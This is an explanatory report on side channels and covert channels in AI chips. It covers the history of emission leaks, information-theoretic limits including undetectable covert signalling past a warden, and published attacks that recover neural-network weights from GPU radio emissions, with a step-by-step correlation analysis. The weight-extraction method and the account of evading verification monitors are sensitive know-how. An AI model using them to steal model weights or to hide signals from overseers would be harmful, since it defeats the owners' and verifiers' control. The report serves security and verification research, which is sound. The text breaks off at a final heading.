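# Information leakage and deliberate covert signalling in side-channel attacks on AI hardware

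## What a side channel is and what a covert channel is

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of computation that reveals information without anyone using it to transmit. A covert channel is a path not intended for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information to a receiver. Both occur on the chips that train and run AI models. The current such a chip draws varies with what it computes, and these variations produce radio waves, heat and small disturbances on the power line. People outside the machine can measure these effects.

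Two situations involving the same GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation, show the difference between a side channel and a covert channel. In the first, a company runs a confidential model on the GPU. An eavesdropper in the next room holds an antenna near the wall and makes recordings, called traces, of the chip's radio emission. The emission may differ slightly between model designs, so with enough traces, and practice on models whose designs he already knows, the eavesdropper may work out the design of the company's model. The design is the secret, the radio field is the medium and the eavesdropper is the observer, but there is no sender because the company is not trying to communicate.

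Now suppose that, with the same chip, wall and antenna, malicious software on the machine has found a file of passwords. It gives the GPU bursts of pointless work, timed so that the radio emission rises and falls in a pattern the observer knows how to read. The software is a sender and picks a signal that is easy to read, so the observer no longer has to interpret whatever the computation happens to disclose. The secret can also be anything the software can reach, including a password that would never have affected the radio emission by itself.

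Both situations occurred on at least one real machine, an IBM 1401 at the Glasgow Schools' Computer Centre, where the security engineer Ross Anderson learned to program in 1972. *Side Channels*, a chapter of his textbook, describes a radio in the machine room that was tuned to the computer's clock. It gave a loud whistle that varied with the data, which some people used to debug their programs. A schoolmate then wrote routines of different lengths and called them in sequence to make the computer play tunes, and nobody there thought of this as a security problem.

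### Leaks that nobody intended

Accidental leakage has the longer history in secret work. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone mixer called the 131-B2. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency (NSA), a Bell researcher testing a mixer noticed by chance that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. By examining the spikes more closely, he could read the message that the machine was enciphering.

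The Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, doubted that anyone could exploit this outside a laboratory. It put Bell's engineers in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a working cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they produced about 75% of the plain text. Bell then built a shielded and filtered mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it as too hot and too awkward to maintain, and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their equipment. The matter lapsed until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered the problem with the same model of machine and read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. In later tests, NSA found that every cipher machine radiated. On machines with rotors, the power-line voltage also fluctuated with the number of rotors in motion, an early case of power draw revealing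 information about a computation.

The problem became public much later, when *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (Wim van Eck, 1985) described work at the Dutch post and telephone company's laboratory on reading computer screens from a distance. The video signal inside a screen of that period closely resembled a television broadcast, so an ordinary television set could show the picture, and an add-on costing about $15 steadied the image for almost any model. Equipment can meet a radio interference standard and still leak data. None of the screens van Eck tested exceeded the proposed limits, yet he got a clear picture at about 50 metres (about 10 metres for screens in metal cases).

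Van Eck also mentions complaints from people whose televisions were picking up information from a nearby travel agency. Neither the viewers nor the agency intended this. Information can leak without an attacker, although it takes one to do harm with it. Attackers seem to have been scarce. *Side Channels* recounts that NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding and realised after the Cold War that usually nobody had been listening.

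### Lampson's confined program and the Orange Book

The term "covert channel" comes from a different field, operating system design, where the concern was deliberate leaks from the start. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by someone else. The program may do its job perfectly and still pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of it. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

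Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three classes. Storage channels are files and similar places that the service can write and its owner can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill, in which the service can encode a few extra bits. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example was the load that a program puts on the system. A service can vary how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, and another program running at the same time can detect the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Such a channel is noisy, but he pointed out that a suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the service has any effect on performance. The second GPU signals in the same way, but through radio emission instead of system load.

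Lampson's use of "covert" and "leak" confuses later readers. "Covert" referred to the purpose of the path, regardless of anyone's intention, although every sender in his note acts deliberately. He used "leak" to mean that a service sends data to the service's owner, whereas people who study emissions now mostly use "leakage" for information that escapes without anyone sending it.

The US Department of Defense wrote the idea into an evaluation standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It appeared in August 1983 and became a department-wide standard in December 1985. The Orange Book defines a covert channel as any communication channel through which a process can transfer information in violation of the system's security policy, and it divides these channels into two classes. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly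 or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its own use of a resource such as the processor, and another observes the effect on response times. Lampson had treated storage channels as separate from covert channels, but the Orange Book made them a type of covert channel. Current US guidance still classifies them this way. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *covert storage channel* in almost the same terms and cites the current catalogue of federal security controls.

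A storage channel can be very simple. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a short and mocking history, Millen recalls that he had just proved mathematically that a system satisfied its security model when he learned that a highly classified process could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. Whether spies ever used such tricks went unanswered for years. Millen reports that Bob Morris finally answered at a workshop with the single word "Yes", but this is thin evidence because Morris gave no example.

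The Orange Book divides covert channels into storage and timing channels. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, an official companion to the standard, Gligor (1993) conceded that the two classes do not differ fundamentally in theory and kept the split only for consistency. The split is also of little use for emissions, because both classes describe one process signalling to another through shared resources, while the receiver of an emission may be an antenna behind a wall.

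Gligor also set out five competing definitions of a covert channel. The fifth, which he preferred, makes a channel covert only relative to a policy. If the policy forbids two parties to communicate, any path between them is covert, but a different policy may authorise the same path. The guide left out channels that only a system's administrators could exploit, on the ground that administrators must be trusted anyway and have easier ways to disclose secrets. That exclusion is reasonable for a military computer with cleared staff, but not for AI hardware whose operator is the party under suspicion.

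### Anderson's rule and its rivals

*Side Channels* distinguishes side channels from covert channels by intent. Both carry information through a medium that nobody designed for communication, but the information escapes by accident in a side channel and on purpose in a covert channel. Several papers on processor security make the same distinction. *Time Protection* (2018) describes the sender in a side channel as an unwitting victim, and says that a covert channel in the narrow sense needs two colluding parties. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) also separates the two by whether the sender means to communicate, and remarks that the literature sometimes appears to use the terms interchangeably.

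*Seeds of SEED* (2021) defines both terms using the idea of an "incidental channel", which is any medium that can carry information although its designer did not intend it to. One example is the difference in power draw between a working processor and a sleeping one. An adversary who watches the power supply while a victim works as usual is using the incidental channel as a side channel. An adversary who also controls the processor's state is using the same physical effect as a covert channel.

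Other papers treat side channels as a kind of covert channel. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) defines a side channel as a covert channel that works without a colluding program inside. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) similarly holds that some covert channels can serve as side channels while the rest need help from an insider. This classification suits people who build defences, because a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which a sender can communicate over it reliably, also limits what an observer can learn from it unaided. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) instead describes how an ordinary channel can become covert through misuse, as when two friends agree that a midnight call which ends at the first answer means "leave the front door open".

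Recent work on verifying international AI agreements conflicts most sharply with these definitions. It assumes a prover, who runs a data centre and makes claims about its use, and a verifier, who checks the claims. One example is *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The post treats the prover as a "covert adversary", someone who cheats only where the risk of being caught is low. The "side channels" it surveys are paths such a prover would use on purpose, including hidden ultrasonic transmitters in server racks, which are not by-products of computation. The post also uses "covert bandwidth" and "leakage" for the same flows.

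*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists "analogue and timing side-channels" among the covert channels that its proposed gateway should erase. The paper defines a side channel as a physical path other than the one a device regularly uses. In its example, an optical fibre officially carries data in the brightness of its light, while the prover hides more data in the light's polarisation or phase.

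This usage makes some sense, because the verifier watches the main link and a side channel is anything that runs beside it. But a cryptographer will take "side-channel bandwidth" to mean the rate at which a machine leaks information unintentionally, when the figure may describe a transmitter that someone built to send information deliberately.

From here on, this report follows Anderson's rule, even where a source uses different terms. A side channel has no sender, and leakage is the information about a secret that its emission carries, which reverses Lampson's sense of the word. A covert channel has a sender, which can be a program, an implant or an operator that deliberately modulates the channel. The channels that MIRI calls side channels are therefore covert channels here. Cankaya and colleagues also count messages hidden inside permitted traffic as covert, but these belong with Lampson's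 legitimate channels and involve emissions only incidentally.

In a borderline case, an eavesdropper sends an AI service queries chosen to make the chip's response especially revealing. This still counts as a side channel. The eavesdropper controls part of the input, but he does not have the secret and so cannot encode it, and the machine is only doing its ordinary work.

### Medium, choice and hardware

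Much of the remaining confusion comes from treating three separate questions as one: which medium carries the information, whether anyone chose the signal, and whether anyone altered the hardware. In the historical examples, the answers vary independently.

| Case | Medium | Who chose the signal | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell mixer, 1940s | Radio and magnetic fields, signal and power lines | Nobody | Unaltered |
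| Van Eck's screens, 1985 | Radio | Nobody | Unaltered |
| IBM 1401 playing tunes, 1972 | Radio | A programmer | Unaltered |
| Typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow, 1984 | Radio | The makers of the bugs | Altered |

*Side Channels* describes sixteen bugs that US staff found inside IBM Selectric typewriters. Each bug stored eight key presses and then transmitted them in one burst.

The medium of a channel does not show whether the signal is deliberate. A "power channel" may be a side channel or a covert channel, and radio appears in every row of the table.

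The state of the hardware is an equally poor guide to whether a signal is deliberate. The 1401 played its tunes on unmodified commercial hardware, and the malicious software in the GPU example needs no hardware changes either. A hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip or device, makes other signals possible, but a sender can do without one. An inspector who opened the case and compared the parts with the official design could find the bug in a typewriter, but would find nothing in an unmodified GPU, even if its software was signalling.

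The choice to signal can also come long before the signal. In 1946 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carved Great Seal of the United States, which hung in his office until 1952. It contained a resonant cavity that acted as a microphone whenever someone outside the building aimed microwaves at it. The people talking in the room did not know they were supplying the signal, and nobody composed a message while the device was working. But its makers had decided in advance that speech in that room would modulate the returning beam, so the carving counts as a sender and the beam as a covert channel. By the same reasoning, a chip counts as a sender if its designer arranges for its emissions to reveal a key.

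## What a willing sender changes in theory

Information theory describes side channels and covert channels with the same model. Let X be what the chip does during a short interval, for example heavy or light work, and let Y be what the observer measures, such as the strength of the radio field. Because of noise, each value of X can produce a range of measurements, with probabilities p(y|x). These probabilities depend on the medium and the observer's equipment, so they are the same whether or not anyone means to communicate. A willing sender changes how often each value of X occurs and in what order.

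### Mutual information and capacity

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits that one observation reveals about X on average:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

The sum runs over every pair of x and y, and p(y) is the overall probability of measuring y. If the measurement is independent of X, every logarithm is zero and so is the total. The formula also depends on p(x), which is how often the chip does x. In a side channel, the victim's ordinary work fixes p(x), so leakage is I(X;Y) calculated with that p(x).

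A sender can choose p(x). The channel capacity C is the largest mutual information that any choice achieves:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender with a long message can communicate with negligible error at any rate below the channel's capacity, C, but not at rates above it.

The victim's behaviour is one of the choices that the maximum covers, so C is at least as large as I. This proof depends on some conditions:

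- The sender must be able to make the chip do everything that the victim's computation makes it do. Malware that can only start and stop jobs may be unable to imitate the fine detail of a multiplication circuit.
- The medium, the noise and the observer must be the same in both cases.
- The sender must have the secret. A program that cannot read a password cannot send it, however fast its channel is.
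- The formula treats each use of the channel as independent of the last. A chip that stays warm after heavy work breaks this assumption, and one then has to compare whole sequences of activity instead of single uses.

An eavesdropper usually wants a secret that helps determine X. *On Conditional α-Information and its Application to Side-Channel Analysis* (2021) describes this for an encryption key. The device computes a value X from the key and a text the attacker knows. The attacker records a trace Y, then guesses the key from Y and the text. No step in this chain can add information about the key, so the trace reveals at most I(X;Y) bits about it, and I(X;Y) is at most C.

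### A bit that is barely visible

Suppose the chip does one of two things, and each observation correctly identifies which one with probability 0.51. The capacity of this channel is 1 − H(0.51), or about 0.00029 bits per use, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) measures the remaining uncertainty. A victim's bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 already leaks this much in a single observation, so in this case a sender gains nothing by changing the input distribution p(x).

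The sender does gain by encoding a message across many uses of the channel. An eavesdropper who wants one fixed bit of a key can watch the chip repeat the same computation m times and go with the majority of his observations. On average, the number of correct observations exceeds half of m by 0.01m, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√m. For 99% confidence, that lead must be 2.33 standard deviations, so √m is about 116 and m is about 13,500. He learns less from each repetition than from the one before, because they all concern the same bit.

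A sender who uses an error-correcting code needs about 1/0.00029, or 3,500, uses per bit. Each use depends on many bits of the message, so the uses do not repeat one another. This is about a quarter as many as the majority vote needs, and the gap widens when the observer needs more certainty. To get all 1,024 bits of a key right with 99% confidence, the eavesdropper needs an error rate of about one bit in 100,000, which takes about 46,000 observations per bit. The sender's limit stays at 3,500, although a message this short would need somewhat more.

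If the sender uses stronger signals, which the observer reads correctly with probability 0.9, the capacity rises to 0.53 bits per use, so a bit takes fewer than two uses. This capacity is about 1,800 times that of the weak signal, so in this example signal strength matters far more than coding. For weak signals, capacity grows with the square of the probability's margin above 0.5, so moving from 0.51 to 0.52 quadruples it.

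The eavesdropper in this example also knew exactly when each repetition began, which real eavesdroppers often don't. *Time Protection* points out that a side-channel attacker has to synchronise with the victim's execution and remove the noise without help. If the attacker aligns the traces badly, averaging them blurs the signal. A willing sender can help by starting each message with a pattern that the receiver recognises.

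A sender can also choose what to send, as the malicious software did when it picked out a file of passwords, and can compress the data first. This makes low rates more dangerous than they sound. Millen recalls that the Orange Book treated 100 bits per second as a high rate because many terminals then ran at that speed. He objects that the most valuable information on a machine is probably a 512-bit encryption key. At one bit per second, a sender can leak that key in under nine minutes.

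### Bandwidth and noise

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the capacity of a radio or power-line channel whose noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the signal's available frequency range. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, signal power divided by noise power at the receiver. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, doubling its power adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, C is approximately 1.44 × B × SNR, so doubling the power doubles the rate.

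MIRI works out how weak a signal must be to keep a prover's covert channel slow. With a bandwidth of 1 GHz, limiting the channel to 1 kilobit per second requires an SNR of about −62 decibels, so the noise is about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal. A signal far weaker than the noise can therefore still carry a message if the band is wide and the receiver knows the code. A real transmitter will fall short of the theoretical maximum rate, and a verifier can lower that maximum by jamming, which raises the noise.

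The formula also caps leakage. The victim's emission is one of the signals of that power and bandwidth that a sender could have chosen.

### The best an eavesdropper can do

In *Best Information is Most Successful*, de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019) used the same theory to prove a lower bound on the number of traces an attacker needs for a given probability of success. The bound depends on the mutual information between the traces and the key. It holds for every method of guessing the key, including correlation power analysis, which compares traces with the power draw predicted for each candidate key.

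The argument needs two steps. If there are M equally likely keys and the attacker wants to be right with probability P, he needs at least

d = P log₂(PM) + (1−P) log₂[ (1−P) / (1−1/M) ]

bits of information about the key. Independent noise in each trace means that m traces supply at most m times the information in one. So m must be at least d divided by the leakage per trace.

For the barely visible bit, M is 2 and P is 0.99, so d is about 0.92 and the minimum is about 3,200 observations. The majority vote needs 13,500, and no other rule needs fewer when the observations are equally reliable and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bound is correct, but here it is only about a quarter of the number needed. It is close to the coding sender's 3,500 because it assumes every observation provides its full 0.00029 bits, and a victim who keeps repeating one bit provides less than that.

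Later work tightens such bounds and applies them more widely. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) covers chips protected by masking, which combines secret values with random numbers so that individual steps reveal less. Béguinot and Rioul (2025), in *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks*, give bounds on measures of how highly the correct key ranks among an attacker's candidates, because estimating these measures directly takes too long for well-protected devices.

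### Does closing the covert channel close the side channel?

Operating-systems researchers have based a method of defence on C ≥ I. *Your Processor Leaks Information* argues that closing a covert channel also removes any side channel that uses the same mechanism. A tester can therefore write one program that leaks as much as possible, instead of examining every program that might leak by accident.

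Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core*, applied the method to the Ariane processor. Their sender, a malicious program, left traces in components such as the cache, a small fast memory. A second program on the same core read these traces by timing its own operations. The researchers found channels through all five components they tested, each carrying between 0.4 and 4 bits per use. The data cache alone gave 833 bits per second, enough to send a 1,024-bit key in just over a second.

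They then added an instruction that clears these components whenever the processor switches programs. The first version still leaked through the data cache, partly because it did not reset the generator that picks which cache entries to replace. After they also cleared the state it had missed, measurements of all five channels were consistent with no leak. The deliberate sender had exposed a small remaining leak that a search for leaky victims could easily have missed.

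A defence against leakage may not limit a willing sender. Both masking and code whose running time doesn't depend on the key protect the key by changing the victim's computation. They don't change p(y|x), the probability of measurement y given chip activity x. A sender on the same chip doesn't have to use either defence, so it can still use the channel at its full capacity.

Even when applied in the right direction, the argument covers only the medium that the tester closed. Wistoff and colleagues leave power draw out of scope, and Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, also exclude temperature, sound and electromagnetic emission. Clearing a cache does not stop an antenna from picking up the chip's activity. The test sender must also be able to do what the victim does, so a test with an ordinary program provides little evidence about a victim that runs on a separate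 encryption circuit.

Calling a channel "closed" is also a statistical claim. Both *Time Protection* and Wistoff and colleagues estimate mutual information from random inputs. They then shuffle the data to break the link between input and output, and estimate again to see how much apparent leakage comes from noise alone. *Time Protection* treats anything below about one thousandth of a bit per use as closed or negligible. Its experiments and those on Ariane allow about 500 uses per second. At that rate, a channel with a capacity of one thousandth of a bit per use would carry half a bit per second, and a sender could deliver Millen's 512-bit key in about 17 minutes.

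A deeper objection is that bits of mutual information may be the wrong measure of an eavesdropper's success. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example by Smith in which two systems each hold a random 256-bit number. System A reveals the whole number when it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. System B always reveals the first 33 bits. B leaks slightly more when measured by mutual information, at 33 bits against about 32. But an observer of A learns the entire number one time in eight, while an observer of B has one chance in 2²²³ of guessing the rest. Capacity does reflect the danger in A, because a sender who could choose the number would use only multiples of 8 and pass 253 bits at a time.

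Capacity can also underestimate leakage. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) explain in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* that capacity measures only what a receiver can decode reliably, whereas an eavesdropper benefits from any improvement in his guesses. They favour maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of guessing any secret that X depends on. In the 51% example, one observation raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.51, a factor of 1.02, so the maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about 100 times the capacity.

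Wu and colleagues also modelled a decryption program whose running time reveals how many ones the key contains, and added random delays as a defence. Both mutual information and capacity understated how much the timing helped the attacker. This matters for defences tuned to a single measure. *Mutual Information Minimization for Side-Channel Attack Resistance via Optimal Noise Injection* (2025) distributes noise to minimise mutual information, and in numerical tests this reduces it more than spreading the noise evenly does, but minimising mutual information does not guarantee that the attacker makes the fewest correct guesses.

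The upper-bound argument is therefore strongest when the capacity is exactly zero, because the measurement then does not depend on the chip's activity and every measure of leakage is zero. If a defence only reduces the capacity, the capacity still limits how many bits can leak, but the eavesdropper's chance of success needs a separate calculation.

It is also risky to rule out a side channel on hardware that supports a covert channel. Heiser and colleagues judged side channels through the shared links between processor cores "likely impossible", since traffic on a link does not show which memory addresses the victim used. Two years later, in *Lord of the Ring(s)*, Paccagnella, Luo and Fletcher (2021) extracted key bits from the timing of traffic on such a link in a CPU. They also built a covert channel of over 4 megabits per second on the same link.

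### The cost of staying hidden

Channel capacity is calculated as if nobody punishes the sender for transmitting. A covert adversary has to consider a warden, an observer who watches the channel to find out whether anyone is sending. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved the square-root law in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. Under their assumptions, the number of bits a sender can pass undetected in n uses of the channel grows only in proportion to √n.

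A warden watching the channel can make two errors. Let α be the probability of a false alarm when nobody is transmitting, and β the probability of missing a real transmission. A warden who guesses blindly has α + β = 1. The sender wants to keep α + β at or above 1 − ε for some small ε, so that watching the channel is little better than guessing.

The warden can look for extra power by averaging over all n uses of the channel. Chance variation in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the sender must reduce the power per use at the same rate to stay hidden. At very low power, the number of bits per use is proportional to the power, as in the Shannon–Hartley formula. The total number of bits is therefore proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n.

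In the proof by Bash and colleagues, the power of each use must stay below 2√2 × ε × σ²/√n, where σ² is the noise power at the warden. If the receiver has the same noise and ε is 0.1, the sender can transmit about 200 bits in a million uses and about 2,000 in a hundred million. The total keeps growing, but the rate per use falls towards zero. They also proved that if a sender tries to exceed √n growth, then as n increases, either the warden becomes certain to detect the transmission or the receiver cannot decode it reliably.

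The law assumes that the noise is Gaussian at both the receiver and the warden, that the sender and receiver share a secret codebook, and that the sender knows a minimum level for the warden's noise. Without that minimum, the proof guarantees only growth slower than √n. According to the overview *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), the shared secret is unnecessary on some channels if the receiver gets a better signal than the warden. The overview also describes queue-timing channels, where a sender with enough secret key can send at a constant rate and stay hidden. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) analyses finite numbers of channel uses, and *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) considers a warden who has extra information.

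For AI hardware, the most doubtful assumption in the model by Bash and colleagues is that the warden sees pure noise when nobody is sending. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) proved a square-root law for channels with a finite set of signals, provided that no mixture of the other signals reproduces what the warden sees when the sender is off. A busy GPU may well violate this condition. Its normal work alternates between heavy and light loads, so a sender who controls the order of the jobs could encode a message in that order while keeping the overall statistics the same.

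If the normal pattern were random and the warden knew only its statistics, such a sender could in principle transmit undetected at a constant rate of up to I(X;Y) bits per use. Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information under the chip's ordinary behaviour, which also measures leakage. A chip that leaks more in normal operation would therefore let a hidden sender transmit at a higher rate.

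## Measured leakage from AI chips that nobody meant to transmit

A side channel requires a chip whose emissions depend on the data it processes, and ordinary digital chips meet this condition. Each transistor is a switch, and the wire it drives behaves like a very small capacitor. Changing the wire from 0 to 1 takes charge from the power supply, and changing it back drains the charge to ground. A wire that keeps its value uses almost no power, so the chip's current rises and falls with the number of wires that change, which depends on the data.

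Suppose a register, a small store inside the processor, holds the binary number 0101. Overwriting it with 1010 flips all four bits, which draws more current than overwriting it with 0110, which flips only two.

A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, and some of the energy escapes as radio waves, so parts that nobody designed as antennas can radiate. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) measured the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with its own GPU, and got their cleanest signal between two capacitors beside the chip. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, their probe picked up nothing useful from the chip's surface, but it still detected leakage from nearby capacitors.

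The clock helps this leakage to travel. A chip's clock is a regular pulse that keeps its circuits in step, and it radiates at its own frequency. The computation changes the strength of that radiation, much as speech changes the strength of an AM radio station's carrier wave. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, a follow-up to BarraCUDA, write the signal as

s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

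Here f is the clock frequency, φ is a fixed phase and A(t) is the strength, which varies with the data. A receiver tuned to f can remove the fast oscillation and keep A(t), so it can be far slower than the clock. On an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card, the researchers tuned to 2,565 MHz. Under heavier load the card reported a clock of 2,865 MHz, but they found almost no signal at that frequency, and the leak at 2,565 MHz continued. They suspect the clock was jumping between the two frequencies.

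A GPU has other carriers, including its voltage regulators and the clocks of its memory chips. In the 2026 conference paper *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues showed that reading and writing the GPU's memory changes the strength of these emissions. The memory clocks on all five of their graphics cards ran above 6 GHz, yet the researchers could detect the same computation anywhere from 5 to 6 GHz, because abrupt changes in strength spread a signal over a wide band. Manufacturers vary clock frequencies to reduce interference at any one frequency, but the emissions remained detectable from several metres away.

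### Guessing one weight

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which it learned in training, and adds up the products. The GPU does this in steps and keeps a running total in a register:

s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j x_j

An attacker who knows the input x_j and the previous total s_{j−1} is missing only the weight w_j. Correlation power analysis finds it by testing every possible value against the measurements. The method works the same way on radio emissions, where researchers often call it correlation electromagnetic analysis. It goes as follows:

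1. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace each time.
2. He picks a candidate for w_j and calculates what the register would hold before and after the step, for every input.
3. He counts the bits that would flip. This count is the Hamming distance, and the attack assumes that the emission rises in proportion to it.
4. He calculates the correlation between these counts and the measured emission at the moment when the register changes.
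5. He repeats this for all the candidates and ranks them by correlation. Rank 0 is the best match.

A simpler version counts the ones in the new value, its Hamming weight, and ignores the old value. Both versions worked on the Jetson boards.

As a toy example, suppose the register holds 5, the true weight is 2 and the attacker knows the weight is between 1 and 4. He records the emission, in arbitrary units, for four inputs. The table gives the number of bits each candidate weight would flip.

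| Input | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Measured emission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Correlation | 0.46 | 0.996 | 0.58 | 0.38 | |

The second candidate is clearly the best match. The attacker then adds 2 times the input to the running total and moves on to the next weight. He attacks partial sums because they let him recover the weights one at a time, whereas the layer's final output depends on many weights that he would have to guess together.

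If the register had started at zero, the candidates 1, 2 and 4 would have tied, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. This may be one reason the first weight in a group is harder to identify. Horvath and colleagues suggest guessing the first two weights together.

On a real GPU the correlations are tiny, because thousands of other operations add noise. After N traces, a wrong candidate's correlation is typically around 1/√N by chance, which is 0.0018 for 300,000 traces. With 256 candidates, the highest correlation among the wrong ones will be about three times that, so the correct weight stands out only if its correlation exceeds roughly 0.005. If the correlation halves, the attacker needs four times as many traces.

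### Testing whether anything leaks

Before attacking a weight, the attacker needs to know where to put the probe and which moment in the trace to examine. The usual tool is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which compares two sets of traces. To test one weight, Horváth and colleagues kept it fixed in the first set and gave it a new random value for each trace in the second, with everything else the same. They then calculated Welch's t-statistic at each moment in the trace:

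t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average emissions in the two sets, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. By convention, an absolute value above 4.5 indicates a leak. On the Jetson Nano, this test needed about 30,000 traces to detect the first weight, far fewer than the attack needed.

With enough traces, the test can detect leaks much too small for an attacker to recover a secret, because t grows with the square root of the number of traces for a fixed difference between the averages. It can also give false alarms. By chance alone, t passes 4.5 in either direction about seven times in a million. A single trace of one layer held 400,000 measurements, which would give two or three false alarms per test if the measurements were independent. Horváth and colleagues checked some of their results by correlating the traces with values they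 knew the chip was computing, and this confirmed the leaks.

The test also requires control of the weights. An attacker does not control the weights of the victim's model, so he runs the test on a similar device of his own.

### Weights recovered at close range

The first version of BarraCUDA attacked a network with two layers of five weights each, running on the Jetson Nano. The researchers had physical access to the device and knew the network's architecture and inputs. They recovered the weights and the biases, which are constants that each layer adds to its sums, after collecting and processing 15 million traces over 10 days. As far as they knew, nobody had previously extracted weights from an NVIDIA GPU in this way. NVIDIA classed the problem as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access to sensitive systems.

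A later version attacked EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image-recognition design, with random rather than trained weights. On the Jetson Nano, Horváth and colleagues report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces for the hardest. On the Orin Nano, which ran the network with 8-bit weights, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer, using about 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million. They removed the heatsinks from both boards to reach the chips.

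These are small parts of a model with millions of parameters. The main obstacle to recovering the rest would be computation rather than collecting more traces, because the attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight. The Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers at once and adds all four products to the register in a single step. In deeper layers, the attacker must therefore guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion combinations to test instead of 256.

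The attacker can avoid this if three of the four inputs are zero, since the sum then depends on one weight. He may be able to choose such inputs in the first layer. In deeper layers he can wait for them, because many networks replace negative values with zero between layers, but he then has to discard most of his traces. Horváth and colleagues considered full extraction beyond their own computing resources, though not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

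Kraken attacked Tensor Cores, a harder target than the general-purpose cores BarraCUDA had attacked. Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do most AI work on modern GPUs. Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores. They knew the architecture and chose the inputs, again setting three out of every four to zero.

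Kraken improves on BarraCUDA mainly by predicting the chip's power draw more accurately. A GPU runs threads, or parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32 called warps. In this network, each warp multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs simultaneously. BarraCUDA predicted the effect of one result on the power draw and treated the other 15 as noise, while Kraken predicts all 16 effects and adds them up. If the 16 contributions were equal and independent, this would make the correlation between predicted and measured power four times as large and cut the number of traces needed to a sixteenth.

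The measured gain is harder to establish because the paper gives two averages for the warp method, 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. It contrasts the second figure with "millions" for BarraCUDA. The 300,000 is most likely BarraCUDA's average, which is exactly that figure on the same board. In that case, Kraken needs about a third as many traces, on a chip running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. The "millions" matches BarraCUDA's results on the older Jetson Nano, or for its hardest weights on the Orin, so it exaggerates the improvement. Even if Kraken does need 300,000 traces on average, the attack is still practical for someone with physical access to the board.

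A second technique relies on a network using each weight many times. An image network, for instance, slides the same small grid of weights across the whole picture. Horvath and colleagues combined the leakage from several uses of a weight within the same trace. By combining three uses, they identified one weight after about 10,000 traces, though they give this as an example, not an average.

All these results come from small boards with one GPU. A data centre GPU has many more of the processing blocks that run warps, and a large model may keep them all busy. Horváth and colleagues expect an attacker would have to locate each active block and perhaps use several probes at once, which would cost more.

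### One weight at a time from a metre away

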